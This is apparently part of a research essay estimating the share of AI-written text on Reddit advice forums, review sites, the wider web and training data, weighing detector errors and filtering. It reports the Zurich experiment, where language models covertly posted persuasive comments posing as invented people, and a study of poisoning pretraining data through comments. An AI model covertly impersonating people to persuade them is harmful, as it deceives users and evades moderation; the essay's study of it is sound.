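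Other detectors are classifiers, which learn the difference from many examples of human and AI text. Pangram, a commercial classifier, splits a text into segments, gives each one a probability of being AI-written and combines the results into an overall label. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 news articles. GPTZero did not flag 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, but flagged only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as human. The choice of detector can therefore noticeably change a count of AI-written text.

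### From flags to a share

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly passes, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The flags in any sample are a mixture of AI texts that the detector caught and human texts that it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

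Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented sample of 1,000 posts, a detector flags 100. If its specificity is 0.92 and its sensitivity is 0.80, the true share of AI-written posts is (0.10 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.72, or 2.8%. AI wrote about 28 of the posts, and the detector caught 22 of them. The other 78 flags are false alarms.

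A specificity of 0.92 is realistic for some detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran a free detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been very rare, and it flagged 1,593 (7.9%). Pangram flagged two of the same pages, neither of them among the 1,593. The same 100 flags in 1,000 posts would imply a true share of about 12.5% with Pangram's near-perfect specificity, but zero with a specificity of 0.90. The estimate also depends on sensitivity, which varies with the material. On a non-English benchmark, the free detector caught only 36% of the AI text and Pangram caught 71%.

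A detector's error rate on web pages may not hold for personal stories, and it can differ between groups of writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 1.9% of posts by probably autistic Reddit users and 1.5% of other posts. The best protection against such errors is to run the same detector on old posts from the forum being studied. If it flags 5% of posts from 2019, a 5% flag rate today is no evidence of AI.

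### Long posts and comments up to 2024

For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments and 4 million posts from 51 large subreddits (Reddit's forums), dated January 2022 to December 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, because detectors do badly on short ones, and counted a text as machine-generated only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. The length rule removed about three-quarters of the comments but only half of the posts, so the study covers stories better than it covers replies.

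The highest monthly share of AI-written comments in any forum was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The fashion forum r/malefashionadvice reached 7.69% and r/askscience 6.33%, both in July 2023. The five discussion forums, which include r/politics and r/changemyview, never went above 1.28%.

The r/teenagers figure is doubtful. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. When La Cava and colleagues read some of them, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attributed to older text generators. But a person typing the same phrase over and over would also produce very predictable text. The highest figure for posts, 7.53% in r/socialism, has a similar problem because it comes from the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT had been available for only a month.

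La Cava and colleagues put the forums closest to AITA in a group they call social support. It includes r/relationship_advice, r/offmychest, r/tifu (where people confess to their own blunders) and r/AITAH, a near-copy of AITA with looser moderation. The highest quarterly share among posts in this group was 4.16%, in r/tifu in the second quarter of 2024, so r/AITAH's share was no higher than that in any quarter.

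La Cava and colleagues conclude that machine text is more common in forums for technical knowledge and social support. Their totals support this claim better for technical knowledge than for social support. Information forums supplied 18% of the long comments and 30% of the flagged ones. Social-support forums supplied half of the long comments but only 27% of the flagged ones, and 81% of the long posts but 71% of the flagged ones. A long text in a support forum was therefore less likely than average to be flagged. Support forums still hold most of the flagged posts because they hold most of the long posts.

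All of these estimates are low by design. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimated share, and La Cava and colleagues say their method can't establish the exact level. They cite an earlier count by Sun and colleagues, who used a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated a share of about 2.5%.

About 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments, and typically about a fifth of those users' comments were flagged. That looks more like people who occasionally use a chatbot than fully automated accounts. However, a threshold this strict would also miss much of a bot's output.

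### Warmth and votes

La Cava and colleagues also compared the social signals in flagged and unflagged comments, using classifiers from earlier research on Reddit. In support forums, flagged comments contained more emotional support and more "status", meaning admiration, appreciation or gratitude. Unflagged comments contained more factual knowledge and more "similarity", meaning shared interests or outlooks. For example, a flagged comment might tell the woman with the kennel bill that she handled a hard situation with grace, while an unflagged one might tell her that the same thing happened to a cousin.

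The warmth of the flagged comments fits the usual manner of AI assistants, but the detection method may exaggerate it. Fast-DetectGPT flags predictable wording, and people often express sympathy in predictable ways, so humans may have written some of the warm comments it flagged. It also missed AI comments written in a less typical style.

Readers didn't seem to mind the flagged comments. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of forum and month that had enough data. They found no consistent difference in 76, while flagged comments did better in 25 and worse in one. Ten of the 25 came from r/relationship_advice. When one flagged and one unflagged comment from that forum were paired at random, the flagged one was more likely to have the higher score, by an average margin of 28 percentage points (about 64% to 36%, ignoring ties).

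The results for posts were more mixed. Flagged posts got more votes in r/AITAH in four quarters and in r/offmychest in two, but got fewer in r/CryptoCurrency, r/writing, r/changemyview and r/tifu in the quarters with a clear difference. La Cava and colleagues suggest that readers examine posts more closely than comments. If so, readers of r/AITAH are an exception, perhaps because they come for well-shaped stories. The comparison matched texts only by forum and date, so differences in topic or the poster's popularity could also explain the votes.

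### Support forums compared with hobby forums

Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the problem of false positives by averaging the detector's scores for each forum instead of labelling individual posts. They measured how each forum's average changed between 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and 2024–25, then compared that change with the change in hobby forums such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. If the detector misjudges a forum's writers by a fixed amount, the error is the same in both periods and cancels out. The comparison used 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments of at least 200 characters.

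In informational forums such as r/legaladvice, the AI-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more than in hobby forums. For everyday stories, the more relevant group is 29 support forums where people want a response from another human being, including r/relationship_advice, r/confession, r/offmychest and r/GriefSupport. Between the two periods, the average score fell by 0.079 in the support forums and by 0.155 in the hobby forums, a relative rise of about 0.075 for the support forums. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 higher than human ones, so this relative rise suggests that the AI-written share grew 3.0 percentage points more in support forums than in hobby forums. The estimate is 4.8 points if based on GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts are harder to detect and scored only 1.56 higher than human ones.

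These figures are relative changes, not the share of posts that AI wrote. If AI wrote 1% of hobby posts in 2024–25, it wrote roughly 4 to 6% of support posts, and if it wrote 10% of hobby posts, it wrote 13 to 15% of support posts. The study can't distinguish between these cases.

Scores fell in both groups, so the estimate also assumes that whatever lowered them in hobby forums would have lowered them equally in support forums. That assumption is open to some doubt, because the share of hobby-forum posts long enough to score doubled, from 21% to 42%. But when Ibrahim and Zaki adjusted for length, the result for support forums changed only from 0.075 to 0.081.

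People also kept posting in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Posts in support forums changed by about −2% relative to hobby forums, with a margin of error from −8% to +5%. That gives no sign of an early collapse in human storytelling, which matters because the small-effect view relies on people continuing to write.

### The replies

In threads like AITA's, the replies contain the verdicts and reasons. Ibrahim and Zaki found no rise in AI-written comments in informational forums relative to hobby forums. In support forums, their estimates ranged from −0.6 to +1.5 points, depending on the detector and the model they used to calibrate it. These results mildly support the argument that a fake story does little harm because real people judge it.

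But detectors are much worse at comments than at posts. A common measure of a detector is how often it rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, where 50% is chance. For comments, Fast-DetectGPT's rate was 79% with GPT-4o and only 55% with GLM-5.2. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, had rates of 94% and 70%. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore say that neither detector can identify comments by the least detectable models.

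Short comments are a bigger gap, because La Cava and colleagues dropped anything under 250 tokens and Ibrahim and Zaki dropped anything under 200 characters. Many AITA replies are a verdict and a sentence of explanation. A program that posted "NTA, she changed the deal without asking" under a thousand stories would not appear in either study, though it could shift the vote on each story.

### The jump in 2025

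The highest credible figure comes from Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), who studied how members of *r/ADHD* manage their time online and, as a side check, estimated how many of the forum's posts were AI-written. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 100 posts of more than 50 words from each year and counted a post as flagged if the label was "AI" or "Mixed". Pangram flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 12.5%) and 21 from 2025 (14.2 to 30.0%).

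Pangram flagged none of the 400 control posts from the early years, so its false positive rate on this forum is probably below 1%. False positives can therefore explain very little of the 21%. If Pangram missed some AI-written posts, the true share was higher.

The sample covers only one forum, with 100 posts a year. Members of r/ADHD often write about having trouble starting tasks, so they may be more willing than most people to let a chatbot write the first draft.

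### Why the three studies differ

| | La Cava and colleagues | Ibrahim and Zaki | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2024 | 2024–25 compared with 2021–22 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Forums | 51 large forums, 18 of them for social support | 29 support forums compared with hobby forums | r/ADHD |
| Shortest text | 250 tokens | 200 characters | Over 50 words |
| What counts as AI | Probability of 0.99 or more | No labels, only a shift in average score | Label of "AI" or "Mixed" |
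| Result for posts | At most 4.16% in a support forum in any quarter | 3.0 to 4.8 points more than in hobby forums | 6% in 2024, 21% in 2025 |

Timing probably explains most of the gap between 4% and 21%. La Cava and colleagues' data stop in December 2024. The r/ADHD sample's estimate for that year is 6%, with an interval extending down to 2.8%, so the two studies hardly conflict for the period they both cover.

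Estimates also depend on what counts as AI text. If someone drafts a true story and a chatbot tidies it, Pangram might label it "Mixed", and Liu and colleagues would then count it. But it might well fall short of the 0.99 threshold that La Cava and colleagues used. They accepted lower sensitivity to get very high specificity. If their threshold caught only a third of AI-written posts, they would measure 4% in a forum where the true share was 12%.

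Ibrahim and Zaki's smaller number, 3 to 5 points, is the gap between support forums and hobby forums. The r/ADHD sample averages 13.5% over 2024 and 2025, which would fit that gap if hobby forums were at about 9 or 10%, but nobody has measured whether they were. r/ADHD may equally have far more AI text than the typical support forum. Ibrahim and Zaki calibrated with posts that a model wrote from scratch, and they warn that text people have edited afterwards may score differently.

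Together, the three studies suggest that AI wrote or substantially revised a few per cent of long posts in advice and confession forums by the end of 2024, and more in 2025. The size of the 2025 increase is uncertain because the evidence for a steep rise comes from a single small sample. None of the studies covers 2026.

The distortion argument depends heavily on whether the AI share is a few per cent or a fifth. At 2%, a kind of story would have to be 49 times as common among AI-written stories as among human ones for AI to account for half of it. At 21%, just under four times is enough, and many ordinary differences in taste between chatbots and people could be that large. But the 21% probably includes true stories that people polished with AI, so invented stories alone would make up less.

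### AITA itself

None of the three studies sampled AITA. The figure people cite for the forum, 23% AI-written, comes from Datomancer, a hobbyist's blog. The blogger wrote a scoring program in about an hour and ran it on 996 of the forum's top posts from the past year. It rated 46 posts, just under 5%, as likely or very likely AI. The 23% also includes 188 posts rated "needs review".

The score is too crude to support either figure. Quotation marks make up 60% of it and dashes another 30%, while spelling, sentence length and a few other features make up the rest. People often quote each other when they describe quarrels, so a human-written AITA post would often score high. The blogger tested the program on only two texts, one of them a ChatGPT story, and never on posts from before ChatGPT, which would have shown the false positive rate. The blogger also warns, in capital letters, that the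 analysis is "almost certainly wrong". Top posts are also a poor sample of the whole forum because they are the ones thousands of readers upvoted.

The same program flagged 32% of top posts on r/AITAH. A higher share would make sense there because moderation is looser, but La Cava and colleagues put the forum's share at no more than 4.16% up to 2024. Even allowing for their strict threshold and the later date of the flagged posts, a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the home-made score produces many false positives.

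Stories suspected of being AI-written can do very well on AITA. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, three psychologists at the University of Cambridge describe a post from May 2025 whose narrator had discovered her husband's affair and told his lover's fiancé. It got 6,200 upvotes and more than 900 comments and made Reddit's front page before the moderators removed it. The psychologists think AI very likely wrote it, citing stock phrases, too many quotation marks and a plot designed to provoke outrage. But human hoaxers also like such plots, and the article gives no proof beyond these signs.

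The best available evidence for AITA is indirect. Its posts resemble those in the support forums, so a reasonable guess is that a few per cent were AI-written by the end of 2024, and a tenth or more by late 2025 wouldn't be surprising. Someone could make a proper estimate fairly easily by running a good classifier on a few thousand random posts from each year since 2019, including those that moderators later removed. They could then use the share flagged in the early years to correct the later figures for false positives.

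### What moderators notice

Moderators see far more of a forum than any researcher does, including posts that disappear within minutes. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews from the summer of 2023 with 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits. The researchers deliberately recruited from forums that restricted AI text, so the interviews are better evidence of how moderators catch it than of how common it is across Reddit.

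Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for telltale patterns in the content, such as certain phrases or a post that keeps repeating a point instead of arguing for it. Six checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four relied on their sense of how people normally write in that forum, and four looked for factual mistakes. Six also pasted suspicious posts into detection programs, though the moderators had limited trust in these. One moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short fiction, found that a program flagged every poem.

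Several of these signals are weak in an advice forum. A moderator of r/museum can find out that a French academic painter never existed, but nobody can look up whether a stranger's sister-in-law wore white to a wedding. People often create a new account to post about their families, so a short posting history is weak evidence of AI writing there. A chatbot can also easily copy AITA's conventions, such as the narrator's age and sex, a tidy account of the conflict and a closing question.

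Checking a suspicious post takes much longer than generating one with AI. A moderator of r/AskHistorians complained of having to read every suspicious answer in full. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said they sometimes watched an account for a while to avoid banning an innocent person. Seven moderators thought that AI text had declined after their forum banned it. The bans may have deterred well-meaning users who read the rules, but a moderator who catches fewer AI posts can't easily tell whether people are posting fewer or hiding them better. The paper's title comes from a moderator of r/news who made a similar point.

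*Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025) describes Cornell Tech research that found the number of subreddits with rules against AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024. This growth shows that concern is spreading, and it is some evidence that moderators are seeing more AI text. But the rules are most common in forums about art and celebrities, where the worry is often about images. Earlier work cited by Lloyd and colleagues found that social-support forums were less likely than others to have such rules.

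Growing suspicion can also inflate estimates. On r/RealOrAI, a forum where people guess whether a picture or video is genuine, the odds that members would call real material fake rose by about 16% a month, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Advice posts are a different medium, but if readers of AITA are also growing more suspicious, a rise in accusations would be weak evidence of how many stories are AI-written.

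### Why people post them

Many people who use AI on Reddit mean well. The moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' study mentioned people who struggle with English, weak writers, and enthusiasts who want to contribute to a forum they admire but don't know enough. One moderator was fine with a post that ChatGPT had "juiced up", as long as the words were still sufficiently the poster's own. On an advice forum, people with these motives mostly post AI-edited text about things that really happened.

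Invented stories can also earn karma, the running score Reddit gives users based on other people's votes. Some forums only let accounts with enough karma post, so an account with a high score is useful to people who want to advertise or spread propaganda. Moderators told Lloyd and colleagues about automated accounts that commented in bulk to build up karma, and about promoters who passed off advertisements for a cryptocurrency as a user's own research. The Cambridge psychologists describe a similar practice on social media more generally, where people build an audience with low-effort, emotional posts and then sell the account. Among other guesses, Datomancer suggests that people post drama to turn it into TikTok videos or to collect human replies for training a model.

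Trolling is another motive, and an old one. Hoaxers such as CartoonsHateHer took some pride in their inventions, but someone who only wants karma has no reason to care about originality.

Motive therefore affects how synthetic stories are distributed across plots. People who use AI to polish true stories presumably have much the same range of problems as everyone else. People who farm karma will concentrate on whatever draws votes, such as weddings, infidelity and inheritances. Such heavy clustering lets synthetic stories dominate a narrow kind of story even when they are a small share of the total. None of the prevalence studies broke its results down by plot, so nobody knows how strong the clustering is.

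### The Zurich experiment

In one case, researchers know exactly which comments AI wrote. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The team wanted to know how persuasive language models are when people don't know that AI wrote what they are reading.

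*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies using GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. A language model then compared the replies, and the one it chose was posted after a random delay. Sometimes another model first guessed the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them personally. In all, 33 accounts posted 1,532 comments.

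Many of the comments contained synthetic anecdotes, although the forum is for debate. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% adopted an identity and 64.7% claimed authority from personal experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the invented people, including a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers who ran the experiment told the moderators they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless.

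They told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit also issued formal legal demands. According to Retraction Watch, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

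Fifteen hundred comments are a tiny fraction of what people write on Reddit, so the episode adds almost nothing to an estimate of prevalence. It does show that an attentive forum offers little protection. r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI comments. Lloyd and colleagues had interviewed two of its moderators in 2023, among 15 in total, and both rated their concern about AI as low. Posters gave many of the accounts the forum's award for changing someone's mind.

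The comments also differed from the warm, agreeable text that La Cava and colleagues' detector picked out. Over 93% of them contained some disagreement or correction, as expected when the task was to argue. A different prompt can change a chatbot's usual manner, so detectors and moderators that rely on recognising that manner will miss people who use such prompts. Jaidka and Ahmed have made their labelled comments public, so researchers could run the detectors on them to measure how much disguised AI text each one catches in real Reddit threads.

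## How much reaches review sites, the wider web and training data

Models learn everyday norms from far more than Reddit, including reviews of plumbers and hotels, blog posts about in-laws, and arguments under news stories. AI-written text probably makes up a larger share of the web as a whole than of the big advice forums. Recent estimates range from 10% of English pages to half of new English articles. Training data has a different mix from the web because developers discard most of what they collect.

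### Reviews

A review is often a short story about fair dealing, as in this invented example.

> Plumber came two hours late and didn't ring. When I went to pay, he knocked £30 off without my asking. Four stars.

The lateness and the discount are the scenario, and the star rating is the verdict. The implied reasons for the rating are that people should ring if they're running late, and that offering a discount unprompted makes up for a lot. From thousands of reviews like this, a model can learn how much lateness people tolerate. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, found that user reviews, personal blogs, comment sections and creative writing all score high for telling events from somebody's point of view.

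Readers don't give a verdict on a review as they do on an AITA post, and whoever orders an invented review usually has something to sell. A business wants five-star reviews for itself and perhaps one-star reviews for a competitor. It has no use for a mixed review, such as one about a tradesman who was late but decent about it. Invented reviews therefore probably add few of the mixed cases from which models can learn the most about what people will forgive.

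Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Because the ban depends on whether the experience was real, a customer can still ask a chatbot to tidy up a true complaint, though an AI detector may well flag the result.

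Academic peer reviews are only loosely similar to customer reviews, but they also give a verdict and reasons, and AI has spread through them quickly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 1,559 reviews that 47 journals had recently published online. The detector Pangram labelled 770 of them (49%) as AI-generated. They also collected 1,258 Reddit comments from autumn 2026, and Pangram labelled a negligible number of those as AI-generated.

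The Reddit sample includes forums such as r/cpp, which is about a programming language, so it isn't much of a guide to AITA. Still, it differs strikingly from the peer reviews. Peer review is an unpaid chore with a deadline, while people mostly comment on Reddit because they want to. If that explains the difference, a guest whom a hotel chain has emailed three times for feedback is more likely to use a chatbot to write a review than one who is furious about the room.

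### Stock and flow

Estimates of AI text on the web measure either a stock or a flow. The stock is AI's share of all the pages online at a given date, and the flow is its share of newly published pages. Since AI text was rare before ChatGPT, the two are roughly linked:

stock = share of pages published since ChatGPT × AI share among those pages

The three main estimates all use Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web.

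| | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues | Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 5.1 million pages in all languages | About 490,000 English pages | 55,400 English articles and lists |
| Period | Crawled January 2019 to August 2026 | Crawled January 2021 to July 2026 | Published January 2020 to March 2026 |
| Detectors | Open Pangram, with Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | Open Pangram, uncorrected | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks |
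| Latest result | 24% of all pages | 10% of all pages, over a third of those published since ChatGPT | 49.9% of new articles |

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that 10% of all pages are AI-written, as are over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Together, these figures imply that pages from the ChatGPT era make up less than 30% of the total. That estimate is rough because it depends on publication dates, which news stories usually have but a roofing contractor's home page usually doesn't.

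Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, found that articles written mainly by AI made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). It also found that the share has stayed around half since early 2025. Search Engine Journal gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 49.9%.

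The figure of a third is lower than Graphite's half partly because it covers everything published since late 2022, including the early months when few people used chatbots. If Graphite's share rose steadily between the published points, and the monthly number of articles stayed the same, its average for the whole period would be about 38%. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about recent English pages.

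### A gap that remains

Visokay and colleagues' 24% is a stock covering all languages. For pages entirely in English, they estimate 32.8%, more than three times Bestvater and colleagues' figure. The difference between stock and flow can't explain this gap, because both figures are stocks from the same archive, taken a month apart and based partly on the same detector.

Bestvater and colleagues may have missed a lot of AI text, because they reported the share of pages that the detector flagged without correcting for its mistakes. In 2021, before ChatGPT, their method flagged about 1% of .com pages, so its false positive rate is roughly 1%. If the true share is 32.8%, then by the formula used earlier for detector counts, the method must have caught only 28% of AI-written pages to end up at 10%.

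That would be a poor score for wholly AI-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram's latest commercial version caught 97% of such text in a large set of benchmarks. The Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' study, also compared the free version with an earlier commercial one. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages and gave reasonably close overall shares.

A difference in what counts as AI text is a better explanation. Visokay and colleagues count any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text, while Bestvater and colleagues count only pages that AI wrote or substantially edited. Visokay and colleagues' uncorrected detector also flagged noticeably more pages from before ChatGPT than they think were AI-written. Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1% of pages from those years, which suggests a stricter cutoff.

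The choice of pages may also matter. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of captured pages across the years studied passed this filter. Even if a sample kept all the short pages and the detector flagged none of them, the flagged share would still be 19%, down from 32.8%.

A tenth to a third is a fair range for English until somebody runs both methods on the same pages. If light editing accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates, the upper end includes many true accounts that people edited with a chatbot, and the lower end is closer to the share that AI wrote.

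### Where the AI text is

The two teams agree more about where AI text is common. Both find several times as much on .com sites as on .edu or .gov sites. Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. They estimate that AI text appears on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Yahoo, WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group.

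The two least central groups make up 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. A home page for a business like these may well be AI-written, but it is unlikely to describe a personal dispute. Much of the new AI text on the web is probably promotional copy, which has less to do with everyday morality than a forum thread does.

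That may also explain why the stock is rising faster while Graphite's flow has levelled off. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. Even with a constant flow, the stock keeps rising as new pages replace old ones. The rise can speed up if AI spreads from articles to other kinds of page, or if owners use AI to rewrite existing pages.

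Only 17% of pages without any English contain AI text, about half the rate for pages entirely in English, and the gap has widened since 2023. English already dominates the public record of advice and complaint, so AI text is most common in the part of the record that models rely on most.

### From a post to a corpus

If the woman with the kennel bill posts her story today, it can influence a future model only if it gets into a corpus, the text on which developers train. Stories usually get there through a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl as a collection of more than 300 billion pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70 to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all major language models, according to Mugglehead, a news site.

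Crawlers can't read pages that require a login, so Common Crawl lacks a lot of social media. Anyone can read AITA without an account, but since mid-2024 Reddit has told crawlers to stay away unless their owners have an agreement with the company, as Google and OpenAI do. According to Live in the Future, a website that relies on other outlets' reporting, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year and OpenAI pays around $70 million. A new AITA post, true or invented, can therefore reach those companies' models more easily than the models of a developer that depends on public crawls.

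Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, but there are signs that it contains a lot of Reddit. Desai and colleagues showed models recent Reddit comments without usernames and asked who had written them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of the comments. It was right 69% of the time for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the forum over the past year, and 2% of the time for people with none. The comments were newer than the model's training data, so it must have learned those people's habits from their earlier writing.

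The rate also varied by forum, from 13% in r/AskAnthropology to 79% in r/cpp. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may take more text from programming forums because such text makes a model better at coding. If so, a developer could license all of Reddit and still train on relatively little of AITA.

Once a developer has a page, software strips out the menus, adverts and other clutter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with web data from Common Crawl up to October 2025. After extracting the text, the developers applied rules to filter out repetitive or low-quality pages. Two other language models then removed leftover advertising and scored each document on qualities such as factual accuracy, grammar and density of information.

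Each step can alter the record of norms. If the extraction software removes replies as clutter, the model gets the kennel story without the verdict or the reasons for it. A grader that rewards good grammar would score a chatbot's retelling of a quarrel higher than a furious post about the same quarrel with no full stops.

The simpler filtering rules remove almost no stories. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists the ones used for Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. One of them removes a page if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of the characters. No coherent anecdote comes near that limit, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

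Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, works on stories that other sites have copied word for word. But if a chatbot rewords a popular AITA post differently for each of ten sites, a filter that looks for matching text will probably keep all ten versions, and the quarrel will look ten times as common as it was.

### What gets through

Filters remove most pages with comments before they reach training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether outsiders could plant text in training data by posting comments on other people's sites, and reports how many pages with comments survive the filters of Dolma 3, a newer version of the same corpus. Rules about the form of the text kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplied together, these rates leave 5.5% of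 the pages, or about one in 18, and deduplication did not change that share.

English pages probably survive at a higher rate. If the language filter mostly removed pages in other languages, an English page would only have to pass the other two filters, and about 14% of English pages would survive.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces machine-made text from the web into FineWeb, a widely used public corpus. The text came from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. The researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, which kept 3% of the maze's pages. The relevant crawl had captured 34 of the 53 pages, so about one should have passed the filters, and the released corpus contains exactly one. That page includes a line about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the language filter had rated the page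 as English with 98.5% confidence.

A low survival rate doesn't make a corpus more human, however, because the same filters remove human pages too. What matters is how likely an AI page is to survive compared with a human one. If AI's share before filtering is *a*, and an AI page is *k* times as likely to survive as a human page, then

AI share after filtering = *a* × *k* / (*a* × *k* + 1 − *a*)

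If AI pages make up 10% of the text before filtering, filters that keep them at twice the rate of human pages raise that share to 18%, and filters that keep them at half the rate lower it to 5%. Quality filters are mainly designed to remove junk, and fluent machine text doesn't look like junk, so there is no strong reason to expect *k*, the ratio of the two rates, to be below 1.

Developers may also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models with at least 330 million parameters, a small size by current standards, eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on text passed through any of five filters. Looser filters would let in more comment threads, along with the human verdicts and reasons in them. But the experiments used web text from before 2023, which contained hardly any AI writing, so they can't show whether the result would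 hold for a 2026 crawl.

### AI's share after filtering

The most direct estimate of AI text in training data is that 31.1% of the quality-filtered web tokens from August 2026 are AI-generated. The figure comes from *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?*, a 2026 paper by Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues about the value of AI-written web text for training. Desai and colleagues quote the figure to help explain why new models, which have trained on so much AI writing, are so good at recognising it. The two papers share several authors, including Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector.

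The 31.1% is a share of tokens and the web-wide estimates are shares of pages, so they can be compared only roughly. It is very close to the 32.8% of English pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the same month. Putting these two figures into the formula above gives a *k* of about 0.9, which means that the filters removed AI and human text at nearly the same rate. If Bestvater and colleagues' 10% is used instead, AI pages would have to be four times as likely as human ones to survive the filters. Filters may favour fluent text, but a difference in definitions seems a more likely explanation than an advantage that large.

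Developers usually combine many crawls, and most of the older ones contain little AI text, so a training set has a smaller share of it than a recent month of the web. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that AI text was on about 2% of pages in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. If a developer pooled every crawl from January 2019 to August 2026 in equal amounts, the AI share would be about 6%. The share would be between 4 and 5% for a corpus that stopped in October 2025, as the one for JoyAI-LLM Flash did.

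Deduplication pushes these averages up. An old human-written page that has stayed online may appear in dozens of crawls, and a developer who keeps one copy of each page discards the rest. A page from last month appears only once or twice, so deduplication removes few copies of it. Developers who favour recent text, so that their models know about recent events, push the share up further. Between about 5% and 30% of a new model's web data could therefore be AI-written, depending on choices that the leading developers do not disclose.

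### How much of it is stories

These figures all describe web text in general, most of which isn't about people. To find where the stories are, Johnson and colleagues took 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma and trained a small model to score each from 1 to 5 on features such as focalization (how much it presents events from someone's point of view), emotion and conflict. The model's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as much larger models' scores did.

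The paper doesn't give an overall share of narrative text, and its sample can't be used to estimate one, because the researchers picked three-quarters of it from passages that an earlier program had rated as story-like. Even so, scores for focalization, emotion, thought, conflict and personal change clustered near the bottom of the scale. If text about what people felt, wanted or quarrelled over is scarce in a sample weighted towards stories, it must be even scarcer in the corpus as a whole.

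Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Reddit makes up only 5% of the mixture Johnson and colleagues sampled, and most of the rest comes from Common Crawl and similar web collections. Reddit's passages also varied more than the corpus as a whole. A developer who wants more stories about conflict can't get them just by adding more Reddit data, because the site contains requests for tattoo ideas as well as accounts of family feuds.

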